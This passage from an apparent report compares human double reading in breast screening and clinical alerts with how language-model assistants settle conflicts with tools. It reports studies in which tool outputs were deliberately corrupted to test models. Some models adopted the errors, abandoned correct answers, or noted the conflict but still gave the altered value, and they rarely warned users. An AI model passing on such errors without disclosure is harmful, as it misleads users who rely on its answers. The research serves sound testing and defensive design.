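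Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, can also be misleading here. At first screenings, readers agreed less often about women with cancer (90%) than about women without it (94%), yet kappa was higher for those with cancer (0.79 against 0.59). Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable when one of the two answers is rare. Someone comparing two AI systems on rare emergencies should therefore report the four raw counts rather than kappa.

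Of the women the readers disagreed about, 680 had a cancer that doctors found at that screening, before the next one or at the next one. They make up 17% of the women with cancer whom at least one reader had flagged. Neither reader had flagged another 2,925 women with cancer. Many of those cancers were probably invisible or not yet there, but arbitration couldn't have helped find any visible ones because the readers hadn't disagreed.

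In Norway, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and if either gives a 2 or more, they discuss the case. If they can't agree, they consult a third. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women through this process. In 7.4% of cases, only one radiologist had given a score of 2 or more. This is about twice the English rate of disagreement, probably in part because a score of 2 means only "probably benign".

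| Norwegian cases flagged by one radiologist | Women | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled after discussion | 8,810 | 697 |
| Dismissed after discussion | 27,008 | 340 |

The 697 cancers were 23% of all those the programme found at screening, and it would have missed them if it had recalled women only when both radiologists agreed. The 340 are the cancers doctors diagnosed within two years of the dismissal. By this count, the discussions caught two-thirds of the cancers in the disputed cases while dismissing three-quarters of those cases.

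Some of the 340 dismissals may not have been mistakes, because the later cancer could have been in a different place, even in the other breast. Still, women whom the radiologists had discussed and dismissed were two to three times as likely to have a later cancer as women whom both had cleared without discussion, so one radiologist's suspicion was still informative after the discussion had overruled it. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening these women again after one year instead of two. When an assistant settles a close disagreement in favour of waiting, it could similarly tell the user when to check back.

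Double reading seems to improve on a single reading. AHRQ PSNet's *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (2018) summarises an analysis of more than 800,000 English mammograms in which adding a second reader led to fewer recalls and more detected cancers. The cancers that only the second reader caught tended to be smaller and less aggressive, and some might never have caused harm.

There is less evidence on whether two readers should confer or a third should arbitrate. Of the 46 centres in an English trial, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports that third readers in the Coventry area recalled 27% of 5,635 disputed cases and found 128 cancers, in 8.4% of the women they recalled. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports that consensus meetings at a unit in Northern Ireland recalled 38% of 815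 women and found 40 cancers, in 13% of those recalled. The meetings look better, but the audits covered different women and years, and neither reports how many of the women who were not recalled turned out to have cancer.

A centre can only settle disagreements that someone records, whichever method it uses. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used data on 1.1 million women from the same English trial to study whether second readers decide differently when they can see the first reader's decision. When the first reader chose to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0% of the time after seeing it. If seeing the decision caused the whole difference, about 2,200 disagreements never reached an arbiter.

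Recalled women were also slightly more likely to have cancer when the second reader didn't know the first reader's decision (22.1% against 20.6%). But each centre chose whether to blind its second readers, and first readers at the blinded centres also recalled fewer women, so the centres may have differed in other ways. The result still supports the earlier advice to send a specialist model the question without the assistant's draft answer.

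### Tumour boards and further tests

A tumour board is a regular meeting at which surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and cancer doctors agree on a patient's treatment. Boards often change the plan. The Calgary paper cites a study by Wheless and colleagues (2010) in which a head and neck board changed the diagnosis, stage or treatment plan for 27% of patients. Showing that the changes helped is much harder, because patients usually get the treatment the board chose, and nobody sees what would have happened under the original plan.

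Boards also disagree with each other. *Changes in multidisciplinary team decisions* describes head and neck cancer patients whose cases went to one hospital's board and then to another's. A new reading of the scans changed the tumour's classification in 25% of cases, but the recommended treatment in only 7%. A hospital could save time by sending the board only disagreements that would change treatment, and an assistant could use the same filter before it interrupts a person.

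The members of a board bring different evidence, such as a scan, a tissue sample or an examination of the patient, so having several language models vote on the same message doesn't reproduce a board.

Another test can settle a disagreement without anyone having to decide whose judgment is better. In breast screening, an arbiter only has to decide whether a woman should have more scans and perhaps a biopsy, not whether she has cancer. Those tests are unpleasant and take time, but they are far more accurate than a second look at the mammogram, so screening programmes accept about four false alarms for every cancer they find.

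An assistant can often do the equivalent by asking the user a question. If the model and an interaction checker give different answers about the man's clarithromycin, the model's answer may be based on the assumption that he takes simvastatin, while the checker's medication list leaves it out. Asking him to read the names off his pill boxes would resolve that better than asking a third model. If both systems had the right list but differed on how dangerous the combination was, checking the boxes wouldn't help, and the question should go to a pharmacist.

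### When one reader is an AI system

The best trial result for AI in screening comes from an arrangement in which radiologists, not the AI, make the decisions. In MASAI, the Swedish trial of about 106,000 women described earlier, the AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a scan has been cleared. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial shows that AI support wasn't much worse but doesn't prove that it prevented any. Sensitivity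 was clearly higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

When an AI system replaces the second reader, its decision counts, and people have to arbitrate when it disagrees with the first reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Google's system on past scans of 45,602 women from two London centres. The researchers paired the first reader's original decision with either the original second reader's or the AI's. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, settled the cases that needed arbitration under each centre's rules. The women's records covered the next 39 months, so the researchers could count cancers that everyone had missed at the time.

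Before arbitration, a human and the AI had together flagged about 473 of the 723 women with cancer, while two humans had flagged about 403. Arbitration reduced these figures to 356 and 347, cutting the first pair's lead from about 70 to 9. The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, 80 of whom had cancers that the screening programme had missed and that were found only later. They also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms.

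*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the work, responds to the 93 cancers on which arbiters overruled the AI by calling for research on trust and on explaining the AI's results. Distrust may explain some of these decisions, but the arbiters also had good reasons to doubt the AI. The researchers knew the position of 84 of these cancers, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. The arbiters could also compare a scan with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI never saw. Recalling all the women on whom they overruled the AI would have meant about 25 false alarms for every cancer, compared with between four and five under the ordinary human procedure.

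So it would be a mistake to recall every woman the AI flags. But a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that panels do set too high a bar for flags that come from the AI alone. Two radiologists and an AI system read the scans of nearly 55,000 women, and radiologists discussed any case that one of the three had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results:

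| Flagged by | Recalled | Had cancer, of those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

The panel found about 10 cancers per 1,000 AI-only flags and about 5 per 1,000 flags from a single radiologist, yet it recalled the AI-only cases a third as often. If it had applied the same standard to both, it would probably have recalled more of the AI's cases or fewer of the radiologists'. But the researchers point out that the panel may have recalled fewer of the AI's cases because the signs the AI picks up are less obvious to a radiologist. Data on cancers among the women the panel didn't recall would help settle the question, and that analysis is still to come, according to the article.

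*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen in which an AI system checked the scans of 10,889 women during normal screening. Panels of radiologists saw the AI's opinion only when it recommended recalling a woman whom the usual two readers had cleared, which happened 1,345 times. The panels recalled only 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, which raised the number of cancers detected by about 10%.

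The reviews were quick, with 63% taking 30 seconds or less. More than half of the dismissals were made because nothing had noticeably changed since the woman's previous scan. That is sensible for most findings, but it could miss a slow-growing cancer. Three-year follow-up isn't available yet, so we don't know how many of the 1,290 women whose flags were dismissed had cancer. The system raised these extra flags for about one woman in eight, and people who dismiss nearly every alert may start to do it out of habit.

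*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* found a similar problem in a survey of 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for bleeding in the skull. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only 3% did when it disagreed. A radiologist with that attitude would almost never let the tool correct a mistake. Some of the distrust may have been justified, though, since fewer than one in five thought the tool's false alarms were acceptably rare.

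Adding an AI reader also moves work from reading to arbitration. In Warren and colleagues' study, human readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated that total reading time would fall by 32% while arbitration readings rose by 60%. Some services let radiographers read scans but not arbitrate, so the extra work there would fall on the scarcer staff who can arbitrate. A builder should estimate how many disagreements to expect before promising that a person will review each one.

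### Three rules for 1,000 messages

An assistant often has no third party to settle a disagreement, so it needs a fixed rule. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 messages about symptoms, 50 of which describe emergencies. The generalist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A specialist triage tool has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. The builder can have the assistant follow the generalist, follow the specialist, or tell the user to get emergency help when either one detects an emergency.

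The generalist alone misses 10 of the 50 emergencies (20%) and raises false alarms on 95 of the other 950 messages (10%). The specialist alone misses 4 and raises about 143 false alarms. If their errors are independent, both miss the same emergency 1.6% of the time (20% × 8%), so the "either" rule misses about 1. Both clear a harmless message 76.5% of the time (90% × 85%), so the rule raises about 223 false alarms.

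The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the last three columns, each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 5, 15 or 100 units.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Harm if a miss counts 5 | If it counts 15 | If it counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist alone | 10 | 95 | 145 | 245 | 1,095 |
| Specialist alone | 4 | 143 | 163 | 203 | 543 |
| Either, independent errors | 0.8 | 223 | 227 | 235 | 303 |
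| Either, specialist's misses all shared | 4 | 223 | 243 | 283 | 623 |

Moving from the generalist to the specialist prevents 6 misses and adds 47.5 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from the specialist to the "either" rule prevents another 3.2 misses and adds about 81 false alarms, so a miss has to be at least 25 times as bad for the move to be worthwhile. Missing a heart attack is surely that much worse than a false alarm, but missing a minor fracture that looks like a sprain may not be.

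The last row shows how much the "either" rule depends on the two systems making independent errors. If the generalist also misses all 4 of the emergencies that the specialist misses, the rule adds about 81 false alarms and catches no more emergencies, so the specialist alone is better however bad a miss is. If the generalist misses only 2 of those 4, a miss has to be about 40 times as bad as a false alarm before the rule is worthwhile. The builder has to count the emergencies that both systems miss, because that number can't be worked out from their sensitivity and specificity.

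The thresholds also depend on how common emergencies are. If only 5 of the 1,000 messages were emergencies, the thresholds would rise from 8 and 25 to about 83 and 264, because there would be fewer misses to prevent and about as many false alarms. A rule chosen using a test set in which emergencies are more common than in real use will therefore escalate too often.

Having people settle the disagreements could reduce the false alarms. If the two systems made independent errors, they would disagree on about 221 of the original 1,000 messages, including about 12 emergencies. Suppose human reviewers did as well on these as the Norwegian radiologists did on disputed scans, keeping 67% of the real cases and 23% of the false alarms. The assistant would then miss about 5 emergencies and raise about 63 false alarms, less than half as many false alarms as the specialist alone. But reviewers would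 have to read all 221 messages quickly enough to help the people in danger.

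## What assistants do when a tool contradicts them

The three rules for emergency messages would all run in software outside the model. That software would receive both answers and pick one. Most assistants have no such software, so the model itself decides whether to accept a tool's result that it wouldn't have reached alone. Several research groups have measured how models make this choice by giving them tools that are sometimes wrong.

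### An agent that copied its tool

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked a language model to sort research papers into 40 subjects. The model saw each paper's title and the start of its abstract. It could also call a graph neural network, a program that had learned from the citations between papers and returned a subject with a confidence score. Papers mostly cite others on the same subject, so citations are a good clue, but they mislead when a paper draws on other fields.

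The model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the type of paper. Its answer matched the one it gave without tools only 17% to 37% of the time. An anomaly score was also available, which the model's instructions described as a sign that the network was likely to be wrong. The model could make up to six tool calls, but it made exactly one on 83% of papers.

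Agreement rose with model size, from about 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. An even smaller model barely managed to call the tool.

Agreeing with a tool can be reasonable. Qwen2.5-7B alone was much less accurate than the network, so copying the network was far better than ignoring it. To measure how much accuracy the agent lost by copying, Wang and Vemuri compared it with an oracle that always made the best choice for each paper among the model alone, the model with the network, and the model with a simple lookup of neighbouring papers' subjects. The oracle gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the agent's.

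| Neighbours on the same subject | Model alone | With network | With lookup | Oracle | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 29% | 13% | 41% | 12 points |
| 30% to 70% | 20% | 44% | 40% | 62% | 18 points |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 81% | 93% | 22 points |

In the last group, the gap was 12 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 22 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model made better use of the lookup. The agent that copied the network stayed as accurate as the network.

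Wang and Vemuri describe the lookup as a better alternative that the agent left unused. This is a little unfair, because the agent with the network had no access to the lookup, and only the designer could have chosen between them. The agent did fail to use the anomaly score, which was available and might have served as a warning. No real system could close the whole gap, just as none could make perfect choices about when to search.

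The model's prompt included an instruction to call tools before answering, which partly explains the high rate of tool use. The near-total copying may also be specific to Qwen, since two other models of similar size, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the network on only 53% and 60% of papers. But those two models were right on only 32% and 36% of papers, while the network was right on 49%.

### Wrong measurements of an eye

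The most direct medical evidence comes from Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads images, to look for glaucoma in 400 photographs of the back of the eye. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, which appears in these photographs as a disc with a central hollow, called the cup, that grows as the disease advances. Three separate programs each traced the disc and the cup on every photograph and returned the ratio of their heights.

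When the model received all three results, it gave wrong answers for 178 images (44.5% of the total) that it had answered correctly without them. The researchers call this evidence hijacking.

A result counted as erroneous if its ratio was off by more than 0.10. The model's accuracy was 0.83 when all three results were correct, 0.61 when one was erroneous, and below 0.5 when two or three were. Some of this fall may be because photographs that confuse a tracing program are also harder to diagnose. That can't explain all of it, because where the tools lowered the model's score most, the same model scored at least 29 points higher without them.

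Despite the 178 flips, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell only from 0.636 without the tools to 0.627 with them. The tools almost certainly corrected some answers too, probably by revealing glaucoma that the model had missed while causing false alarms in healthy eyes. If glaucoma is rare among the photographs, a few corrections can offset many flips in this measure. Balanced accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the tools made almost no difference, though they changed nearly half the answers.

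### Why a model can't set a wrong result aside

Medical tools often fail without signaling an error. A tracing program that follows the wrong edge in a dim photograph still returns a ratio, in the same format and with the same apparent precision as a correct one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes failures that a tool signals, such as a timeout, from failures in which the tool reports success but returns empty or damaged content. This distinction accounted for almost all of the variation in how models behaved after a failure. A plausible wrong number is harder to notice than either kind of failure.

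A model also has no single confidence score for comparing results as different as a traced outline, a written report and a textbook passage, any of which can be wrong.

The deeper problem is that a language model computes its answer from everything in its context. A person can decide to disregard a measurement. A model has no reliable way to give a piece of text zero weight, and an instruction to ignore it only adds more text. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues express the effect of a set of tool results *A* as

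*v* = log *q*(*y* | *x*, *A*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)

where *x* is the photograph, *y* is the correct diagnosis and *q* is the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 80% before it sees the results and 40% afterwards, *v* is log(0.4/0.8), or about −0.69. The results have made the correct answer harder for this model to reach.

In classical information theory, a measurement computed from a photograph adds no information to the photograph. An ideal reader could make the measurement unaided, and a bad measurement would do no harm because the reader could ignore it. Real models can't reliably make the measurement or ignore a bad one, which is why the same tool can help on one image and hurt on the next. Where a model can't ignore bad results, a filter can compensate by removing them first.

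### Whether stronger models resist

Much of this evidence comes from small models. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from several companies with three kinds of tool. They secretly replaced the relevant part of each tool's output with a plausible error, then counted how often the error reached the final answer, both overall and on questions the model could answer correctly without a tool.

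| Tool | Adopted the error | Adopted it despite being right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Relying on a search engine for recent events is sensible, since the model's knowledge may be out of date. But models also gave up correct answers about facts that never change. All 14 models first answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. When given altered search results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey whose earlier flight never reached orbit.

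Yang and colleagues then gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the error 49% to 59% of the time, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. They did better than the average of the 14 but still gave up many correct answers. These figures are only a rough guide to current assistants, because 90 questions leave wide margins of error and the companies have since released newer models.

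Plausible errors misled models the most. When the altered search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, models adopted it only 12.6% of the time. In medicine, dangerous errors are usually plausible ones, such as a dose for the wrong age group or the label of a related drug.

Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports that even after medical models had received all the evidence in a case, they remained susceptible to misleading advice from clinicians.

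A tool that is always wrong can be worse than no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that require facts from more than one encyclopedia page, and scored how closely their answers matched the correct ones. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 65.8 with the right pages, 52.7 with no pages and 2.8 when every search returned the wrong pages. With the wrong pages, it used nearly all of its eight permitted steps, so it may often have run out of steps rather than answered from the wrong pages.

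A single bad result did much less harm if the model could search again. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with the right pages, 22.3 with none, and 39.1 when only the first search returned misleading results. An assistant that gets only one call before answering cannot recover this way.

### Models that ignore a correct tool

The opposite failure is common in difficult mathematics. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined open models trained to reason at length and run code along the way. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the output of its code, and in more than half of those conflicts the model kept its own conclusion. In one example, the code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, the result of its own reasoning. Cases in which the model discarded a correct result made up at least 15% of the errors for every model and test set in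 the study.

Older general models both rejected correct tool-based answers and accepted wrong ones. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) had models answer each question once from memory and once with tools, then asked them to settle any difference. GPT-4o kept its answer from memory in 41.9% of the cases where only the tool-based answer was right, and took the tool-based answer in 41.7% of the cases where only its answer from memory was right. The weakest models almost never replaced a right answer from memory with a wrong tool-based one.

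Those weak models may have been right to rely on memory. When QwQ, a mid-sized open model, gave different answers from memory and with a tool, the answer from memory was right about six times as often. For GPT-4o, the tool-based answer was right more than twice as often as the one from memory. The model writes the request to the tool and reads the result, so a model that does this poorly gets poor answers even from a good tool.

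### When each failure dominates

In Yang and colleagues' data, six models answered 94.2% of the search questions and 99.8% of the arithmetic questions correctly when the tools returned correct results, so they seldom ignored a good result. When the results were wrong, the same models adopted 75.4% of the errors from search and 40.2% of those from code. On short questions where the tool's output contains a ready-made answer, adopting errors is clearly a bigger problem than ignoring correct results.

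Ignoring good results seems to become a bigger problem than accepting bad ones when a model has already reasoned to a conclusion before the result arrives, as in Xu and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues found that two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors from all three tools when they reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning may therefore lead models to accept fewer bad results but ignore more good ones.

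A model may also be better at resisting a tool's errors when it can see the evidence for itself. In *ToolGate* (2026), a model used visual tools to answer questions about images. When it was already right and a tool returned something wrong, its answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This figure is rough, because two automatic annotators disagreed on 35% of the cases, but it is far lower than the rate for web search.

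The damage from each failure also depends on how often the tool is wrong, which tests with deliberately altered results don't measure. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the specialist alone was right on 10 and the generalist alone on 5. If the assistant accepts 90% of the repairs and half of the harmful flips, its accuracy rises from 85% to 91.5%, which is better than always deferring. If a warning about unreliable tools then halves the flips again but cuts the accepted repairs to 75%, accuracy falls slightly, to 91.25%. Making an assistant more sceptical is worthwhile only if it keeps most of the repairs, or if the flips it prevents are much more dangerous than the repairs it loses.

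### A checker that doesn't see the draft answer

Zhang, Catalano and colleagues' remedy is to let a second copy of the model decide which tool results the first copy may see.

1. Each tool's result goes onto a card along with the material behind it. For the eye photographs, this is the ratio and the traced outline laid over the image.
2. The checker receives the original photograph and all the cards. It looks for cards that contradict each other, but it accepts or rejects each one by comparing it with the photograph, since several tools can agree on the same mistake.
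3. The answering model receives the photograph and only the accepted cards. It answers eight times, and the majority answer stands.

Like a blinded second reader in breast screening, the checker never sees a draft answer, so it can't favour the results that support one.

Any filter also shortens the model's input, which could help or hurt no matter how well the filter chooses. The researchers therefore compared the checker with a random filter that let through the same number of cards for each case. They ran this comparison on three tasks and scored the two imaging tasks by balanced accuracy.

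| Cards the model saw | Glaucoma | Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.676 | 65.0% |
| All | 0.627 | 0.821 | 72.3% |
| Random, same number as the checker | 0.637 | 0.803 | 71.8% |
| Chosen by the checker | 0.730 | 0.837 | 72.9% |

The checker beat the random filter on all three tasks, so its choice of cards helped beyond just shortening the text. It beat using every card by 10 points on glaucoma, where the tools made the most errors, and by much less on the other tasks.

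No fixed policy was best on every task. Using no tools scored less than one point higher than using all of them on glaucoma, but much lower on the other two tasks, including more than 14 points lower on the chest X-rays. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues conclude that any fixed choice loses heavily on some task, which is true in comparison with the checker. But a builder who had to choose between all and none would do well to choose all.

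The checker let through 87% of correct cards and 19% of erroneous ones for eyes with glaucoma, and 76% of correct cards and 22% of erroneous ones for healthy eyes. Without the photograph, it let through more of the erroneous cards (27% for eyes with glaucoma and 31% for healthy eyes). A checker for drug questions should likewise be given the user's message and medication list as well as the label. It could then detect that the assistant had fetched the label for azithromycin when the man asked about clarithromycin, but not that a label was out of date, because nothing in his message would contradict it.

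Separating the checker from the answering model seems to matter more than the extra reading. When the answering model called the tools and judged the raw results itself, it scored 0.606 on glaucoma, below its score with no tools. On the chest X-rays it scored 0.814, not far below the checker's score, so a builder with fairly reliable tools may gain little from adding a separate checker.

Rejecting bad tool results does little to improve answers if the assistant has no other good source. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried accepting a page only when repeated searches returned consistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B and very unreliable searches, this method rejected nearly all the bad pages, and the researchers detected none among the pages it accepted. Yet the answers improved only modestly, because the model then had to answer from its own poor memory. Similarly, an assistant that rejects a drug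 label should fetch another one before it answers.

### Learning which tool to trust

A checker judges each result separately and keeps no record of which tool tends to be right. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained an agent to learn this from experience. Its two tools, MedGemma and Lingshu, are medical models that answer questions about chest X-rays. During training, the agent called both and was instructed to side with one at random when they disagreed. It earned a reward when its final answer was right, so it gradually learned which tool to trust for each kind of question.

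The trained agent answered 73.8% of 618 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu alone and 66.7% for MedGemma. The same model without this training scored 69.3% when it combined the two tools, which is worse than Lingshu alone. On one question, the model without this training chose Lingshu's wrong answer, probably because Lingshu gave a more detailed explanation. The trained agent chose MedGemma's correct answer to the same question, even though it came with no explanation.

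When the tools disagreed and one of them was right, the trained agent picked the right one 63.8% of the time. Other methods did so 46.6% to 57.5% of the time. The reported percentages imply about 174 such conflicts, so the trained agent beat the next best method by about 11 questions. The tools' overall scores imply that always choosing Lingshu's answer would have been right in about 56% of these conflicts. Most of the other methods therefore did no better than this rule, and the trained agent did moderately better.

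The agent picked the right tool in 89.7% of conflicts in one of the test's three question sets, but only 56.3% in the largest. It also learned from other questions in the same collection, so what it learned about each tool's reliability may not hold at a different hospital. Any update to either tool would make that knowledge out of date. A builder who can't retrain a model could get part of the benefit by settling conflicts with a table of each tool's accuracy by type of question. The test protocol above would produce such a table.

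### Gates based on confidence

A simpler idea is to override the tool whenever a basic signal suggests it is wrong. Wang and Vemuri tried this on the research papers in their study. Their gate used the neighbour lookup when enough of a paper's neighbours shared one subject, and the network otherwise. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% for papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, but fell from 29% to 18% for papers whose neighbours mostly didn't. Overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%.

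A trained router that combined four signals, including the network's own confidence, reached 49.6%. Wang and Vemuri estimated that the best possible gate using those four signals would reach 51% to 54%, while the oracle scored 65.6%. Closing most of the gap to the oracle seems to require information that the signals don't contain. Their first trial, on a single sample of papers, had suggested a gain of seven points, but the gain disappeared when they repeated the trial on five samples, so builders should be wary of a gate that has been tested on only one sample.

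Xu and colleagues had more success using a model's confidence on mathematics problems. Their method measures how sure the model was of the code it wrote by taking the probability of its top choice for each piece of code and calculating the geometric mean, so that 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. If this mean is above a threshold, the method inserts a sentence telling the model to accept the code's output. Otherwise it tells the model to think again. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

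The difference probably comes from where the errors arise. A computer runs code as written, so a wrong output usually means that the model wrote the wrong code, and its confidence while writing is a useful clue. The graph network and the eye-tracing programs make mistakes even when the request is good, and the model's confidence in the request doesn't help detect those mistakes. Confidence is therefore a better guide for calculators than for image classifiers.

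### Warnings, labels and compulsory checks

Telling a model to be careful helps a little. When Yang and colleagues instructed six models to verify any suspicious result with further tool calls, the share of tool errors they accepted fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the search figure to 67.6%, but they also rejected more correct results, and their accuracy when the search results were correct fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

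Reliability labels did no better. The models still adopted 70.3% of the errors when search results were labeled "Low" reliability and the prompt told them to take the label into account. Additional training also had little effect. The most successful method reduced one model's adoption of errors by less than five percentage points and made it slightly less accurate when the results were correct.

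The models often had the information they needed to reject the wrong result. In the arithmetic tests, simple classifiers reading three models' internal activity could tell correct results from altered ones almost perfectly. Two Qwen models that reason in writing mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the cases where they went on to give the altered number, and wrote down the correct value in 64% to 73% of them. This resembles the earlier finding that models can register the need for a tool without calling one. Hedging is also a poor sign that a model is being careful. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B hedged more in its first step when it went on to fail.

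Only 4.2% of final answers that contained an altered search or code result warned the user that something might be wrong. Excluding one model that gave such warnings unusually often, the figure was 1.5%.

Compulsory checks look more promising. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 mathematics problems and altered one tool result in each. Both models had solved every graded problem with unaltered results. With the altered result, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and Sonnet's to 81.5%. When the software made each model review its work after its first answer, both returned to 100%. When calling a checker was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, largely because the models seldom called it.

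The perfect score overstates how well the method works, because the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool and the fault disappeared if the model repeated its call, which it did in 11 of the 55 compulsory reviews. An outdated drug database would return the same wrong entry every time, so the compulsory check for medical questions should use a different source.

A dissenting source can help even when outnumbered. In *ROUNDS*, models were more accurate when one clinician gave the correct diagnosis and four endorsed a wrong one than when the models received only the misleading advice. If two drug databases disagree, the assistant should therefore show the model both entries rather than let the software drop the one that fewer sources support.

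## Presenting specialist advice so that people neither ignore nor obey it

Doctors accept some wrong advice from computers and reject some correct advice, as language models do with tools. Researchers have studied both mistakes in clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians about a particular patient but leaves the decision to them. The most familiar example is a warning that pops up when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Doctors override most of these warnings and prescribe the drugs anyway.

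### How often doctors ignore warnings

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies covering all kinds of drug alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

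Overriding a medication alert is often the right decision. The patient may have taken both flagged drugs for years without trouble, or the allergy in the record may be a mistake. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides, and the share they judged appropriate varied with the type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63% to 100% |
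| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 88% |
| Older patients | 14% to 57% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% |

The share of overridden drug-interaction alerts that reviewers judged appropriate to override varies too widely between studies to tell us much about doctors. In two studies that both covered 2009 to 2011, the shares were 12% and 68%. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, so the gap probably comes from differences in the studies' criteria and in the alerts they sampled.

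The 68% figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, but doctors still overrode 60% of the rest. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 158 inappropriate. Of those, 34 put the patient at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 risked heart damage.

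### Why people stop reading alerts

Ray and Wilson (2026) define alert fatigue as dismissing alerts because there are too many or they are irrelevant, and note that researchers lack clear criteria for recognising it. A common cause is a low positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right).

Suppose doctors write 1,000 prescriptions, 10 of which are dangerous. A sensitive checker catches 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the safe ones. A selective checker catches only 70% of the dangerous ones but clears 99% of the safe ones.

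| | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct | Share that doctors read | Dangerous prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive checker | 108 | 9 | 8% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Selective checker | 17 | 7 | 41% | 80% | 5.6 |

Doctors learn to dismiss the sensitive checker's alerts because 92% of them are false alarms. The shares of alerts that doctors read are invented, but the selective checker stops more dangerous prescriptions than the sensitive one as long as doctors read more than about a quarter of the selective checker's alerts.

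Doctors don't spend long on each alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large health system in which alerts interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours. That is less than five seconds per alert, too little time to check a patient's record.

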